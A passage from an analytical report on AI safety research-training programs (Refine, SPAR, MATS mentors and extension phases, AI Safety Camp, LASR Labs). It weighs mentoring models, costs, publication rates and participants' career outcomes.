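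In hindsight, Shimi wished the teaching had included more explicit exercises, a broad tour of existing research, and an early period spent finding as many holes as possible in people's models of alignment. Participants eventually learned to think about the problem in depth, but they could have done so sooner. Chin's post for the first blog post day was titled *I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time*, which suggests that at least one participant was still working out the basics when the writing began.

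Shimi observed that his mentoring would have been more effective if participants had been taught better at the start. While they were still learning what the problem was, he had to spend time translating their ideas into a form that applied to alignment, which left him less time to improve the ideas. A program with few mentors therefore has a strong reason to teach the basics well first.

This would probably make the research better, but it might not make it more diverse. The tour of existing work would teach participants the established approaches even more thoroughly, and Shimi had designed Refine to keep them from absorbing those approaches too early. He may have been right that people can learn what others have tried without adopting their assumptions. But even without the tour, the two participants who had their own research ideas ended up fairly close to existing work. They had come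 from the same communities as everyone else and read the same researchers before they started. Refine removed the individual mentor but left these other influences in place, so it was a weak test of whether mentors are what makes newcomers think alike.

### Was the verdict too harsh?

In May 2024, during an online discussion of what kinds of people AI safety teams needed, one commenter said that Refine had been more successful than Shimi thought. The commenter argued that even a program that did everything right would rarely lead to a genuinely new direction, and that most of its successes would be variations on existing approaches. By that standard, the two participants with their own research ideas would count as successes.

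The commenter was right that a single cohort provides little evidence about a rare outcome. If one in ten people who went through such a program would found a radically different agenda, a cohort of five would still contain no such person 59% of the time. At a rate of three in ten, a cohort that size would contain none about one time in six. The researchers Shimi took as models were Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger, Steve Byrnes and a few others, in a field of perhaps 200 people, so even one in ten would have been an excellent result.

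A reader of the retrospective asked whether anyone had similar figures for MATS or other programs meant to produce conceptual researchers. Shimi didn't know of any, so there was nothing to compare his score with. A program that assigned everyone a mentor might also have scored zero. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a June 2023 review of Conjecture, concluded that Refine seemed not to have achieved its goals, but its evidence was Shimi's retrospective, so it wasn't an independent check.

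Shimi also gave his verdict very early. Participants had had three months, whereas Wentworth thought newcomers needed five years. Another person in the 2024 discussion thought that getting started on a new conceptual direction took about ten times as long as Refine had allowed. In 2026 the organizers of AFFINE, the seminar built on peer tutoring, argued that the only predictable way to produce presentable work quickly in an unsettled field is to adopt someone else's framing of the problem. If so, asking participants to publish after a week may have pushed them towards familiar ideas, although it also brought them the feedback Shimi had promised.

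The commenter who defended Refine agreed that it had been too short, but would only have felt comfortable running a much longer program if it were flexible enough not to hold participants back. Someone who spends two years on an unusual idea might have done better work elsewhere in that time. The other commenter suggested judging such programs by whether established thinkers believed that participants were on their way to promising new directions. Those thinkers would look for resourcefulness, the ability to discard ideas as well as produce them, and a willingness to face the hardest parts of the problem. This could be measured much sooner, but it would rely on the opinions of people whose assumptions the newcomers were supposed to question.

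On that measure Refine's results look mixed. Participants were praised for their understanding, but Shimi remarked that everyone lacked something needed for independent research. His verdict still seems reasonable on the question he had asked, because he had promised radically different agendas and had none to show, but it shouldn't be read as a judgment of everything the participants had learned.

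The pilot provides too little evidence to judge mentor-light programs in general. Shimi changed several things at once, including how he chose people, what he taught them and how much direction they received, and five people are too few to separate the effects. The pilot does show that people without their own mentor can write steadily for three months when a generalist is available to discuss their work. Shimi also learned whom his advertising reached from a single round of applications.

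AI Safety Camp is an uncertain second case. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who took part in its spring 2022 edition, said that MATS could not have replaced it for him, and that he understood the camp to be aiming for a structure that worked without established mentors. Shimi, who had been involved in what was apparently the same edition, thought it had followed the apprenticeship model. Given this disagreement, it is hard to attribute Bushnaq's benefit from the camp to a lack of mentors.

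The five participants' careers would be better evidence than any survey. Linda Linsefors was a mentor at AFFINE in 2026, which fits Shimi's prediction that participants would contribute to the field. It is much weaker evidence of what Refine did for her, because two of the five had been deeply involved in alignment before the program began.

### Why there was no second cohort

In July 2022, Shimi wrote that if Refine succeeded, Conjecture would prioritize repeating and expanding it. By November he had no plans for another cohort. Pursuing Refine's goal properly would have taken more effort, and he had come to doubt that it was the right goal. Training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would actually solve alignment, to the people being trained. This might be sensible with decades to spare, or if the organizer had no ideas of his own. Shimi thought there might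 be little time, and he was leading a team at Conjecture that studied how to tackle the problem. He also thought he was worse at field-building than most of the field-builders he knew.

His other reason was that MATS was doing a great job of training conceptual researchers and seemed open to some of his ideas, though four months earlier he had argued that it could not produce the variety the field needed. A reader pointed out that the two programs still differed in the same ways. Shimi replied that when he had the idea for Refine, most of the other programs either did not exist or were not well established, and people outside America had nothing they could attend in person. He had given the MATS organizers material about productive mistakes and the untidy history of science. He did not expect MATS to reach out to people with very different backgrounds, though he thought PIBBSS might.

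MATS did not replace Refine. In the 2024 discussion, a MATS staff member said the program wanted to support novel ideas where it could, "but we aren't Refine". The same person, who could also recommend grants, was willing to consider funding a revival of Refine. The commenter who had defended Refine offered to help design a revival and perhaps to mentor, if someone else led it.

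## Graduate students and program alumni as mentors, from 2023

Refine had still depended on one experienced researcher. From 2023, other programs looked for supervisors among early-career researchers, such as graduate students and recent alumni of training programs. These junior mentors did nearly all the work of supervision, from proposing a project and choosing the team to meeting with it regularly and judging the results.

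### The case for junior mentors

At MATS, well-established researchers usually led the streams, which were groups of scholars working under one mentor. When the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS), a university group, launched the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) in spring 2023, it argued that graduate students and some MATS scholars could also supervise if they had exciting project ideas and were willing to guide undergraduates (BASIS, 2023). It believed that many potential mentors had "implementation-ready" ideas but no easy way to find a team to carry them out.

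An undergraduate on a first project often needs help with things a doctoral student does every week, such as setting up an experiment or working out why the code gives a strange result. The doctoral student may also remember what beginners find confusing, although no program seems to have tested whether this improves supervision.

The available figures do not clearly show whether junior mentors also have more time per person. SPAR asks mentors for two to ten hours a week, but those hours cover a whole team, whereas each MATS scholar could expect one or two hours. Kairos, which now runs SPAR, counted 309 participants on 80 projects in fall 2025, or nearly four per project. A mentor who divided the time equally would have between half an hour and two and a half hours for each participant. Since each newcomer may get no more attention than at MATS, the gain comes mostly from having more mentors.

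People also can't learn to supervise without having someone to supervise. In its call for summer applications, SPAR (2024) told prospective mentors that they would develop leadership and mentoring skills while a team helped them get more research done. If that works, today's junior mentors will be better at supervising in a few years, when the field will presumably need them more.

### What could go wrong

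A junior mentor who has finished only one or two projects has seen few research directions fail, and may choose a weak problem that a team will then spend three months on. SPAR limits this risk by restricting what less experienced mentors can propose. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty and staff at AI companies can propose any project within the program's focus areas. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars must propose projects close to their current research, and undergraduates can mentor only in exceptional cases.

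This seems a sensible rule, because people are more likely to notice a bad idea in a subject they know. It also means junior mentors mostly extend the research they were trained in. If Shimi is right to worry that newcomers absorb their mentors' assumptions, junior mentors will probably pass those assumptions on to their own mentees.

Junior mentors also have less experience managing people. A scholar who is stuck may need a different problem, a simpler experiment or just a few more days, and it takes practice to tell which. Kairos (2026) said it hoped to hire research managers for SPAR to support "newer or less experienced mentors", so it evidently thought some of them needed help, but it did not report how often they had run into trouble.

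References are harder to fix, because a grantmaker or employer is less likely to know a graduate student and trust their standards, even though the student can describe a newcomer's work as accurately as a professor can. Rocket and colleagues report that when MATS asked scholars about career obstacles at the end of the winter 2023–24 program, one named letters of recommendation and connections with senior researchers. SPAR warns applicants that well-known mentors attract more competition, and advises them that a project's fit with their skills and goals matters more than the mentor's profile. That is probably good advice for learning to do research, but it may be less good for someone whose next application depends on who will vouch for them.

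### SPAR's first round

BASIS took its name and many of its materials from a similar program run by Stanford AI Alignment, another student group. It brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants, from Berkeley and elsewhere, on 11 listed projects. Other university groups had tried smaller research programs and struggled with too few organizers and mentors. BASIS's organizers expected one central administration serving several universities to ease both problems.

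Four of the 12 supervisors listed SERI MATS among their affiliations: Walter Laurito, Leon Lang, Marius Hobbhahn and Asa Cooper Stickland. Others came from Berkeley, the research organizations FAR AI and Redwood Research, and the AI company Anthropic. The first round was therefore more a test of a broader mentor pool than of junior mentors alone.

The projects varied in how much they depended on the mentor's judgement. Cooper Stickland's team studied how well language models can identify gaps in their knowledge, and Hobbhahn's team tried to detect hidden faults in small models. Erik Jenner, at Berkeley, supervised a literature review. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic offered open-source software projects to help students become research engineers. Literature reviews and software projects are fairly safe choices for a first-time supervisor because a student can learn a lot from them even if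 the topic proves unproductive.

Mentors decided how many participants to take, how to interview them and how selective to be. BASIS hoped this freedom would also attract senior researchers, and that applicants from many universities would let mentors set higher standards. It thought the model could grow if the application process identified capable students and the organizers had the resources to help mentors manage their projects. This help matters more for junior mentors, who are less likely to have managed a team before.

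SPAR and AI Safety Camp both depended on someone bringing a project and leading a group through it. SPAR's organizers put more emphasis on students and on the mentor's control over who joined.

### From a dozen projects to more than 130

SPAR soon expanded beyond Berkeley, with student groups at Stanford and Georgia Tech helping to organize it. By summer 2024, a small team outside the universities was running it online and accepting non-students. Its mentors could be graduate students, academics, full-time or independent researchers, or alumni of full-time programs such as MATS. Kairos, founded in mid-2024 to help more people enter AI safety, took over running SPAR with the spring 2025 round.

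| Round | Organizer | Projects | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | BASIS | 11 listed | 38 |
| Spring 2025 | Kairos | 46 offered | No figure found |
| Fall 2025 | Kairos | 80 | 309 |
| Spring 2026 | Kairos | More than 130 offered | No figure found |
| Later in 2026 | Kairos | No figure found | Well over 500 expected |

SPAR expected just over 200 participants when it advertised its fall 2025 round, but took in about 50% more. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) called the next round the largest that any AI safety research fellowship had held.

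Kairos could grow this quickly because each extra participant cost it little. It had only three staff in January 2026, and they also ran other programs. According to an earlier version of SPAR's website, SPAR paid neither mentors nor their teams, although it covered computing costs for some projects. Mentors could withdraw a project if they liked none of the applicants. Otherwise, SPAR expected them to meet the team every week and each member every week or two.

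SPAR has not said how many of the projects were led by graduate students or program alumni, or whether those projects went worse than the others. The number of projects does not show how many mentors were junior, because some were senior. The published list of mentors includes the professors Dawn Song and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. SPAR also named Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and several major universities among the employers of its spring 2026 mentors.

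### What is known about SPAR's results

SPAR does not seem to have published a completion rate or an independent evaluation. The available evidence is mainly growth figures, along with examples of success and a few totals that the organizers compiled themselves.

The nearest figure to a completion rate is from spring 2025, when SPAR had advertised 46 projects and SPAR (2025) promised more than 40 at its Demo Day, an online event where teams present their work. This apparently high proportion is only a rough guide to completion, because teams can present unfinished projects and the 46 include any that mentors cancelled before they began. The Demo Day page also said that projects from the round had been accepted at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The round began in February and NeurIPS takes place in December, so SPAR either added the NeurIPS claim later or was referring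 to earlier projects.

SPAR could probably do better than this with the information it already has. *Mentor*, a listing for the program, says teams must submit midterm and final reports. Counting the final reports would give a completion rate, and outside researchers could grade a sample of them without knowing how senior each mentor was.

SPAR's spring 2026 website says that most projects result in papers. Kairos counted more than 50 publications from the program, which had supported over 800 people. Both may be true, because several people share each paper and some papers never go beyond a preprint. But nobody outside the program can check the claim about most projects without knowing how many were completed.

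Kairos also used an AI agent to search for former participants who now held full-time jobs in AI safety, and staff checked each result by hand. They found about 80 people in organizations that Kairos considered central to the field. This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because other people can verify that someone has a job. However, the 80 came from all of Kairos's programs, including one for organizers of university groups, so the figure doesn't give a success rate for SPAR. Kairos believed it had been the main influence on a large share of them, based partly on surveys before and after its programs.

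Mentorship is still in short supply, even with more mentors. SPAR received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, for the round in which Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos said that many of the additional applications were of lower quality, but that the number of good ones had also risen.

### New mentors at MATS

MATS brought in new mentors too, though it kept its standards higher. In summer 2023, 5 of its 15 mentors were new: Ethan Perez, Janus, Nicholas Kees Dupuis, Jeffrey Ladish and Claudia Shi. In winter 2023–24, 16 of 23 were new.

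Some of the new MATS mentors, such as Perez at Anthropic, were already established researchers. Others were closer to the people BASIS had in mind. Of the new winter mentors, Jenner and Cooper Stickland had both supervised SPAR projects the previous spring, and Francis Rhys Ward had supervised master's projects and worked with AI safety programs in Oxford and Cambridge. At least these three had practised in less selective settings first, which suggests that smaller programs can help prepare people to mentor at MATS.

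Prospective mentors filled in a form, which the MATS executive team reviewed. The team considered how much each person's research might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of them, and whether the work might open up a new approach. It also considered their research and mentoring experience, what they would do without MATS, and how supporting them would affect the rest of the field. An inexperienced mentor with an unusual agenda could therefore be chosen over a more experienced one whose research already had plenty of support.

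MATS had few volunteer mentors to choose from. In a discussion of the summer 2023 program, a staff member said that MATS had turned down only about two volunteers, despite a broad call, but acknowledged that better outreach might find more. If so few people volunteered, relaxing the experience standards would not have produced many more mentors unless MATS also found people who had never thought of applying.

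Scholars seemed about as happy with their mentors after the influx. They rated them 8.0 out of 10 on average in summer 2023, when a third of the mentors were new, and 8.1 in winter, when more than two-thirds were. This is mildly reassuring, but the averages combine new and returning mentors, and MATS changed other things between the two programs. Scholars may also give a high rating to a mentor who has chosen a poor research problem.

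### The first scholar or the eighth

In both programs, MATS had too little money to admit every scholar its mentors wanted, so the executive team decided how many places each mentor would get. It tried to give each place to the mentor with whom one more scholar would do the most good. In principle, it never gave mentors more places than they said they could handle, but two winter mentors ended up above their limit.

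This rule does not always favour new mentors. MATS said that it might give an experienced mentor four scholars before giving a less experienced mentor even one, but it might also decide that a new mentor's first scholar was worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. The rule compares the value of adding one more scholar to each mentor, so even an excellent mentor can rank below a new one after taking on enough scholars.

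MATS did not explain why the eighth scholar should be worth less. For some mentors, one reason might be that seven others already share their attention. In the survey, one in five mentors said that an additional scholar would have reduced the time they spent with their other scholars, while 95% said it would have taken time from their own projects. The eighth scholar may therefore do well while the field loses some of an experienced researcher's work.

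A new mentor also loses research time but gains a first experience of supervising at MATS. This benefit is largest with the first scholar and probably very small by the eighth. It lasts beyond the program, but MATS described its general approach as "greedy", meaning it focused on making the next program as good as possible instead of saving resources for later ones. A rule that fully counted future supervision would presumably give new mentors more places.

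Despite its new mentors, MATS had only 63 scholars that winter, compared with 60 in its summer research phase. Most mentors received fewer scholars than they had asked for. MATS attributed about 18 of the winter places to a cut in the scholars' stipend from $40 an hour to $30. Because funding was so limited, the new mentors mainly gave scholars a wider choice of research topics and supervisors.

### Scholars who became mentors

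In 2022 the MATS organizers hoped that scholars would go on to supervise others, and Jesse Hoogland did so. According to MATS, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training while he was a scholar in Hubinger's stream for two phases of an earlier program. He then helped organize two conferences on related subjects, became executive director of the research organization Timaeus, and joined MATS as a mentor in winter 2023–24.

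Cooper Stickland is probably another, since BASIS listed him under SERI MATS while he was supervising for SPAR. Jessica Rumbelow, also a new mentor that winter, may be a third. MATS says it helped create her company, Leap Labs, and Hobbhahn's Apollo Research, but does not say there that she had been a scholar.

These cases show that someone could go from scholar to mentor within a year or two, but not that MATS caused the change. Cooper Stickland was at the University of Edinburgh and might have supervised students without the program. Hoogland seems to owe more to it. He found his research area there and called the program the "inflection point" that set him up to become an AI safety researcher.

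### Did mentoring make people better mentors?

After the winter program, Rocket and colleagues asked mentors how much better their mentoring ability was than it would have been had they not taken part. The average answer was 18%. This figure is hard to interpret because mentoring ability has no natural unit. One mentor might have been thinking of confidence and another of how quickly their scholars made progress. Nobody asked the scholars of returning mentors whether the mentoring had improved.

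One mentor planned to take two or three interns that summer at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, and thought that without MATS they might have felt confident enough to take only one or two. They estimated that the program had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months. This answer is still a guess, but it is more useful than an 18% improvement that nobody can observe, because it concerns how many interns the mentor would supervise, and the field is short of supervisors.

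The same mentor thought the experience had been more valuable than the research the scholars produced, partly for unusual reasons. But far fewer mentors said that MATS had advanced their particular agenda than had expected it to, which MATS attributed mainly to first-time mentors hoping for more than was possible in ten weeks. New mentors probably can't count on getting much of their own research done, although SPAR presents this as one of the main reasons to take part. Those who volunteer mainly for the extra help may not return.

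### AI Safety Camp and AI Safety Hub Labs

Two other programs used teams so that each supervisor could reach more people. At AI Safety Camp, a research lead directed each project's participants, and the organizers supported the leads. *This Might Be the Last AI Safety Camp*, a funding appeal, reported 130 participants on 26 projects, an average of five each. The topics ranged from mechanistic interpretability to copyright litigation. If money stayed short, the organizers were prepared to support the leads for only the first two and a half months of a later edition and let them run the rest on their own.

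This arrangement gives the lead a lot of work, particularly in a large team. One group at a later camp, which reported intermediate results on how neural networks handle numerical data that changes over time, listed 23 members. AI Safety Camp also lists a paper that another team submitted to a conference, so some groups produced formal research. A list of outputs can't show how much supervision each member received or how many people left early.

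The camp commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess its impact. According to the organizers, one preliminary result was that the camp produced a new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. The stipend for a MATS scholar in winter 2023–24 was about $12,000 for the ten-week research phase, before housing and office space. But the MATS figure covers every scholar, including those who would have become researchers anyway, while the camp's figure is supposed to count only new researchers. The camp's figure therefore depends heavily on how Arb decided who counted as new.

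The organizers quoted the estimate while asking for donations. One past participant found it hard to see how the camp could do harm. But a commenter on the AI Safety Camp appeal thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing to support it in its current form, and asked whether anyone had written the case against it. Arb's figure measures whether people entered the field, so it doesn't show how much was due to good leadership by a research lead and how much to spending several months with other people who wanted to do the same work.

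AI Safety Hub Labs, later renamed London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, relied on more experienced supervisors. One supervises each team of three or four, and LASR's staff provide support and management. Each team writes an academic-style paper, which LASR Labs (2024) planned to take 13 weeks of full-time work in London. A supervisor who meets the whole team for an hour helps three or four people at once, although each gets less advice on their own skills and plans.

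LASR has published the clearest output figures of these programs. LASR Labs reported that workshops or conferences accepted papers from four of its five groups in 2023, and that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five of its papers in 2024. It later said that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. Outside reviewers made these decisions, and LASR reported the share of papers accepted, not only the successes. However, workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and a paper by four people doesn't show which of them could lead the next one.

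LASR also says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. That figure is impressive if it covers everyone, but LASR chose people who were already looking for such jobs, and there is no comparison with similar applicants it rejected. Its results are good evidence for giving a team a definite goal and an experienced supervisor, but much weaker evidence for using junior mentors, because a graduate student leading the same team might have chosen a question that was not worth a paper.

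## Extension phases, 2022 to 2024

MATS scholars spent part of their time in Berkeley, about ten weeks, learning about the field and choosing a project, whereas LASR gave its teams 13 weeks and a definite goal. MATS therefore added an extension phase of about four months, in which selected scholars continued their research and had less contact with their mentors.

In its retrospective on the April–July 2024 extension, MATS reported that almost all the scholars had joined because they were excited to continue their research. They felt they had only just built momentum in the main program and were far from publishable results. Publications also mattered for their careers. When Rocket and colleagues asked scholars about obstacles at the end of the winter 2023–24 program, over 60% named their publication record.

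### From an informal offer to an office in London

The organizers first offered an extension in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, saying they would be happy to keep funding promising scholars after the two months in Berkeley, at the mentors' discretion. They did not say for how long or where. For the next cohort, SERI (2022) advertised possible two-month extensions in Berkeley or London, starting in late February 2023. SERI MATS (2023) then offered the summer scholars a four-month "Autumn 2023 Cohort", probably in London, if their mentors and the funders approved.

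Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, began funding the London side in October 2022, while Refine was still running. Its first grant gave Conjecture $457,380 to provide office space and operations support for scholars who had started in Berkeley (Open Philanthropy, *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*). A second grant of $245,000 followed in April 2023 for the third MATS cohort (Open Philanthropy, *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*).

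Visas were one reason to leave California. Scholars who entered under the US visa waiver program could stay for at most 90 days, long enough for the main program but not for another four months. MATS says scholars can get a visa to do independent research in London for up to six months. Another reason was that some mentors worked in time zones closer to London's.

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for safety researchers, opened in September 2023 and became the extension's main site. Two members of its founding team, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, also worked at MATS. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued that researchers are less productive alone, and that an ordinary office has nobody to help with a software package or spend ten minutes criticizing a new idea. LISA also housed small organizations such as Apollo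 Research, so scholars could meet possible employers at lunch. Open Philanthropy later gave the office £640,000 over two years (*London Initiative for Safe AI — London Coworking Space*).

Fewer scholars used the office than planned. Rocket and colleagues expected 56% of the spring 2024 group to work from LISA, but the share was 45% according to the later retrospective, a difference of about four people. Of the scholars who signed up for a place there, 58% came regularly, 25% less often and 17% hardly at all. If those shares apply to all 16 or so London scholars, only about nine of the 36 people in the extension worked at LISA regularly. Almost half worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons.

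| | After summer 2023 | After winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars in the main program | 60 | 63 |
| Applied for the extension | 33 | 50 |
| Accepted | 25 | 36 |
| Based in London | 16 | 16 to 20 |
| Based in Berkeley | 2 | 4 |
| Remote | 7 | 12 to 16 |

MATS accepted about three-quarters of applicants both times. The extension grew because more scholars applied, 79% of the winter group compared with 55% of the summer group. The first of these extensions had 26 people according to the later retrospective, one more than MATS had originally reported.

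### Who could continue

When choosing scholars for the extension, MATS considered whether their mentors endorsed them, how graders had rated their research plans, and whether they had found outside funding. Scholars wrote the plans halfway through the main program, explaining which danger from AI their research addressed, how it would reduce that danger, and what they would do next. Ten alumni graded the winter plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. Rocket and colleagues say that the grades only occasionally influenced decisions, so the mentor's opinion and outside funding probably mattered more.

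Outside funding usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, both of which had also supported MATS. The funders assessed scholars independently of their mentors, but many scholars reused parts of the research plan in their grant applications, so the graders and the funders were partly judging the same document. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $316,000 for the program in June 2022.

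Grants became harder to get. The Long-Term Future Fund received 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, while the money available for this kind of work fell. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year. In mid-2023 the fund also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met the new standard.

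The fund had accepted half of the applications it considered in detail between January 2022 and April 2023. Linchuan Zhang and colleagues reported that it accepted 159 of 672, or 24%, over the next 11 months. These figures cover all of the fund's applicants, and MATS scholars may have done much better. Still, a scholar who missed the extension in late 2023 for lack of a grant might have received one for the same proposal 18 months earlier. Grant decisions are an imperfect way to judge research because they also depend on how much money the funder has.

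### Four months with less supervision

During the winter program, scholars spent a median of two hours a week communicating with their mentors, and an average of three. MATS intended contact to become less frequent in the extension as scholars grew more independent, but it has not published how many hours mentors gave. Some may have given very few. Former scholars advised their successors to prepare for "potential mentor absence" and to agree in advance on how much help they could expect. Research managers, staff who checked on scholars' progress, provided some of the support that mentors did not.

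MATS imposed almost no formal structure. Scholars could start late, and many planned around conference deadlines, such as the NeurIPS deadline on 22 May, about seven weeks after the phase began. The London group had short weekly talks and visited Google DeepMind's office, where scholars could discuss their projects with safety researchers. Otherwise, scholars in London had far fewer events than in Berkeley and more time to run experiments and write.

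Most scholars liked having more freedom, and nobody dropped out. But some felt isolated or struggled with motivation, and they suggested optional group discussions, milestones and more contact with other scholars. When MATS asked scholars about their goals, a third said they had fallen short, a third said they had met them, and a third said they had exceeded them.

Less supervision could also waste time. One group of scholars set out to extend an earlier scholar's research without knowing that person, and MATS thought an early introduction could have saved several weeks. It wanted research managers to make more of these introductions but found this difficult across whole cohorts. It also expected mentors to point scholars to related work, which a mentor who knows the area can do quickly if the two still talk often enough for it to come up.

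### Publications and jobs

The evidence on results came from far fewer than 36 people. Sixteen, most of them based in London, answered a survey towards the end of the extension, and 18 took part in a follow-up about five months after it ended.

About 75% of scholars published their research as a paper, a forum post or a codebase. This is a fairly low bar, since anyone can post code online without review. Peer-reviewed papers would be better evidence, but MATS describes its figure for them in two ways. In the summary, it says a conference accepted work from 57% of the scholars who had published something. In the main text, it says 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. If the percentages apply to all 36 scholars, that is about 15 people on the first reading and 20 or 21 on the second.

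Either number is respectable for people who had mostly started their projects that winter, though MATS did not separate main-conference papers from workshop papers.

In the follow-up, 11 of the 18 respondents (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed, with no paid position in academia or elsewhere. Six respondents were independent researchers, and four were doing PhDs. Some were continuing independent research while they looked for a permanent job, so "working full-time on AI safety" did not always mean having a permanent one.

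MATS also gives two figures for how many scholars joined organizations. In its summary, it reports that 6% (one person) were working at technical safety organizations, but it later reports that about 17% (three people) had found work at "established orgs". With the second figure, the categories add up to the full 18 scholars: six independent researchers, four PhD students, three employees, three unemployed people, one person building skills in industry and one founder. The two extra employees may have joined organizations that MATS did not count as technical safety organizations.

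Eighteen scholars, half of the cohort, did not take part in the follow-up. The true share working full-time on safety would be 31% if none of them did and 81% if all of them did. MATS acknowledged that respondents might not be typical, but said the findings matched what staff had heard informally from alumni. People without jobs may have been less willing to reply, or may have had more time to.

Most scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, a company that develops the most advanced AI models. Several tried, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one succeeding. One person joined such a company in a technical role outside safety. Another who had wanted a job at one was unemployed.

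In the survey towards the end of the extension, at least 60% of scholars were already worried about their technical readiness, and some mentioned labs that asked for three to five years of engineering experience. Four more months of research could produce a paper but not that much experience. Fox and colleagues also thought that even strong scholars struggled to find safety jobs after MATS because there were too few positions.

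Other plans worked out better. Two people whose first choice was a PhD entered or continued one, and one who had planned to start an organization co-founded Decode Research. Another was hired by a safety organization and thought this probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. MATS noted that five months is a short time to judge a career, but it still regarded the three cases of unemployment as a partial failure in how it had prepared scholars. It planned to offer more career coaching, identify people at risk earlier and help scholars develop backup plans.

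### Was the extension the most valuable part?

Sara Price, a MATS scholar, called the extension "the most valuable part of MATS" because she had more time to explore independently and to work with people from other streams. MATS did not say how many scholars agreed with her. Many others said the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could assess.

The extension is easy to overrate because the results appear during it. A paper finished in July depends on work from the main program, including a question chosen in winter, early experiments and a mentor's corrections. Scholars can reasonably say that they would have abandoned a project without the extra time, but they can't separate the value of that time from the value of the ten weeks before it.

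These scholars were also likely to do well without the extension. MATS had accepted only 15% of applicants to the winter program, and the scholars in the extension had wanted to continue and passed a further selection based on their mentor's support, their plan and their funding. People who meet those criteria have a good chance of publishing something within a few months anyway.

The grant makes the extension's value especially hard to judge, because a scholar with outside funding could presumably have spent the same four months on the same project without MATS. The extension added some mentoring, a research manager, contact with other scholars and, for those who used it, an office. The best way to measure its value would be to compare its scholars with others who had similar grants and worked alone.

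MATS did not have such a comparison group, but it could have followed up with the 14 winter applicants who did not join and the eight from the summer before. They were probably somewhat weaker candidates, and 22 people are too few for a precise estimate. But if nearly as many of them had published papers, it would be hard to argue that the extension was the most valuable part of the program.

### More mentoring, or the same mentoring for longer?

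Mentors were supposed to spend less time per week on each scholar during the extension, but for another four months. MATS has not published the actual figures, so those given here are only illustrative. At two hours a week, the ten-week main program would take 20 hours of mentoring per scholar. A 16-week extension would add eight hours at half an hour a week, or 16 at an hour a week. For 36 scholars, the extension would take between about 290 and 580 hours, enough to mentor roughly 14 to 29 new scholars through the main program.

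The extension yields more research per hour of mentoring, because a scholar who needs half an hour of advice for a week's work takes less of the mentor's time than one who needs two hours. But it does not let a mentor train more people, and the extra hours may come from the mentor's own research or from time that a newcomer could have had.

Eight hours of advice during the extension are probably better spent than the first eight hours with a newcomer if they help a scholar finish a first paper and learn to work alone, but not if the scholar would have finished anyway. In 2023 and 2024, MATS also had too little money to fill every place its mentors offered, so if the extension had ended, not all of these hours would have gone to new scholars.

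But it could have given mentors a rest. The summer 2023 research phase began on 10 July, and the winter group's extension ended in late July 2024. A mentor with scholars in every phase between those dates would have had no break longer than about two and a half weeks.

### Longer extensions in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, the MATS extension was longer than the main program. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a ten-week program followed by a funded extension of six to 12 months in Berkeley, London or remotely. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists the same length, but MATS may have updated it later, because its wording closely matches the 2026 version. Other programs now offer similar extensions, including the Pivotal Research Fellowship, a nine-week program at LISA that gives strong projects up to six more months of funding, mentorship and workspace.

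Scholars, whom MATS now calls fellows, no longer seem to need an outside grant for the extension. MATS (2026) advertises $7,680 a month for living costs and another $8,000 a month for computing, so a full year would cost up to about $188,000 per fellow. Fellows avoid the uncertainty that extension scholars faced in 2023, when grants were scarce. But MATS also loses an outside opinion on whether the research deserves more time, and each extension now costs much more than before.

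Most fellows now continue to the extension. In 2024, 57% of the main cohort did so, and MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 75% of fellows continued. *Autumn 2026* says that MATS accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants in recent cohorts, which is consistent with the 75% figure if nearly all fellows applied. The announcement for the autumn program says that over 80% of all fellows receive an extension. That figure may refer to a different cohort, or it may be the acceptance rate among applicants, misreported as a share of all fellows.

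Job prospects may also have improved, at least for some fellows. MATS says that those mentored by Anthropic researchers frequently receive funding and continued mentorship, usually publish a paper as first or joint first author, and often find long-term jobs at organizations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. That would be a marked change from 2024. But MATS gives no numbers, and these fellows' mentors work for a company that might hire them.

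The longer extension makes mentors' time a more pressing concern. *Applying to MATS* lists mentorship among the things that continue throughout the extension, and MATS is moving to three programs a year. If a mentor took new fellows every four months and all of them stayed for a further year, the mentor would eventually be advising about three earlier groups while teaching the newest one. Even half an hour a week for each earlier fellow would then total more time than many mentors gave a single scholar in 2022.

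## From Scholar Support to research managers, 2023 and 2024

Some of a mentor's weekly work doesn't require a senior researcher, such as asking whether a scholar met last week's goals, noticing that two teammates have fallen out, or finding out why an experiment still hasn't run. MATS tried giving this work to its staff, first in summer 2023 through Scholar Support, an optional and confidential coaching service. The following winter it mostly replaced this with research managers, who met scholars regularly and told mentors how the scholars were doing. Mentors valued the research managers, but the typical mentor gained only about four hours from them over ten weeks.

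### Optional, confidential coaching

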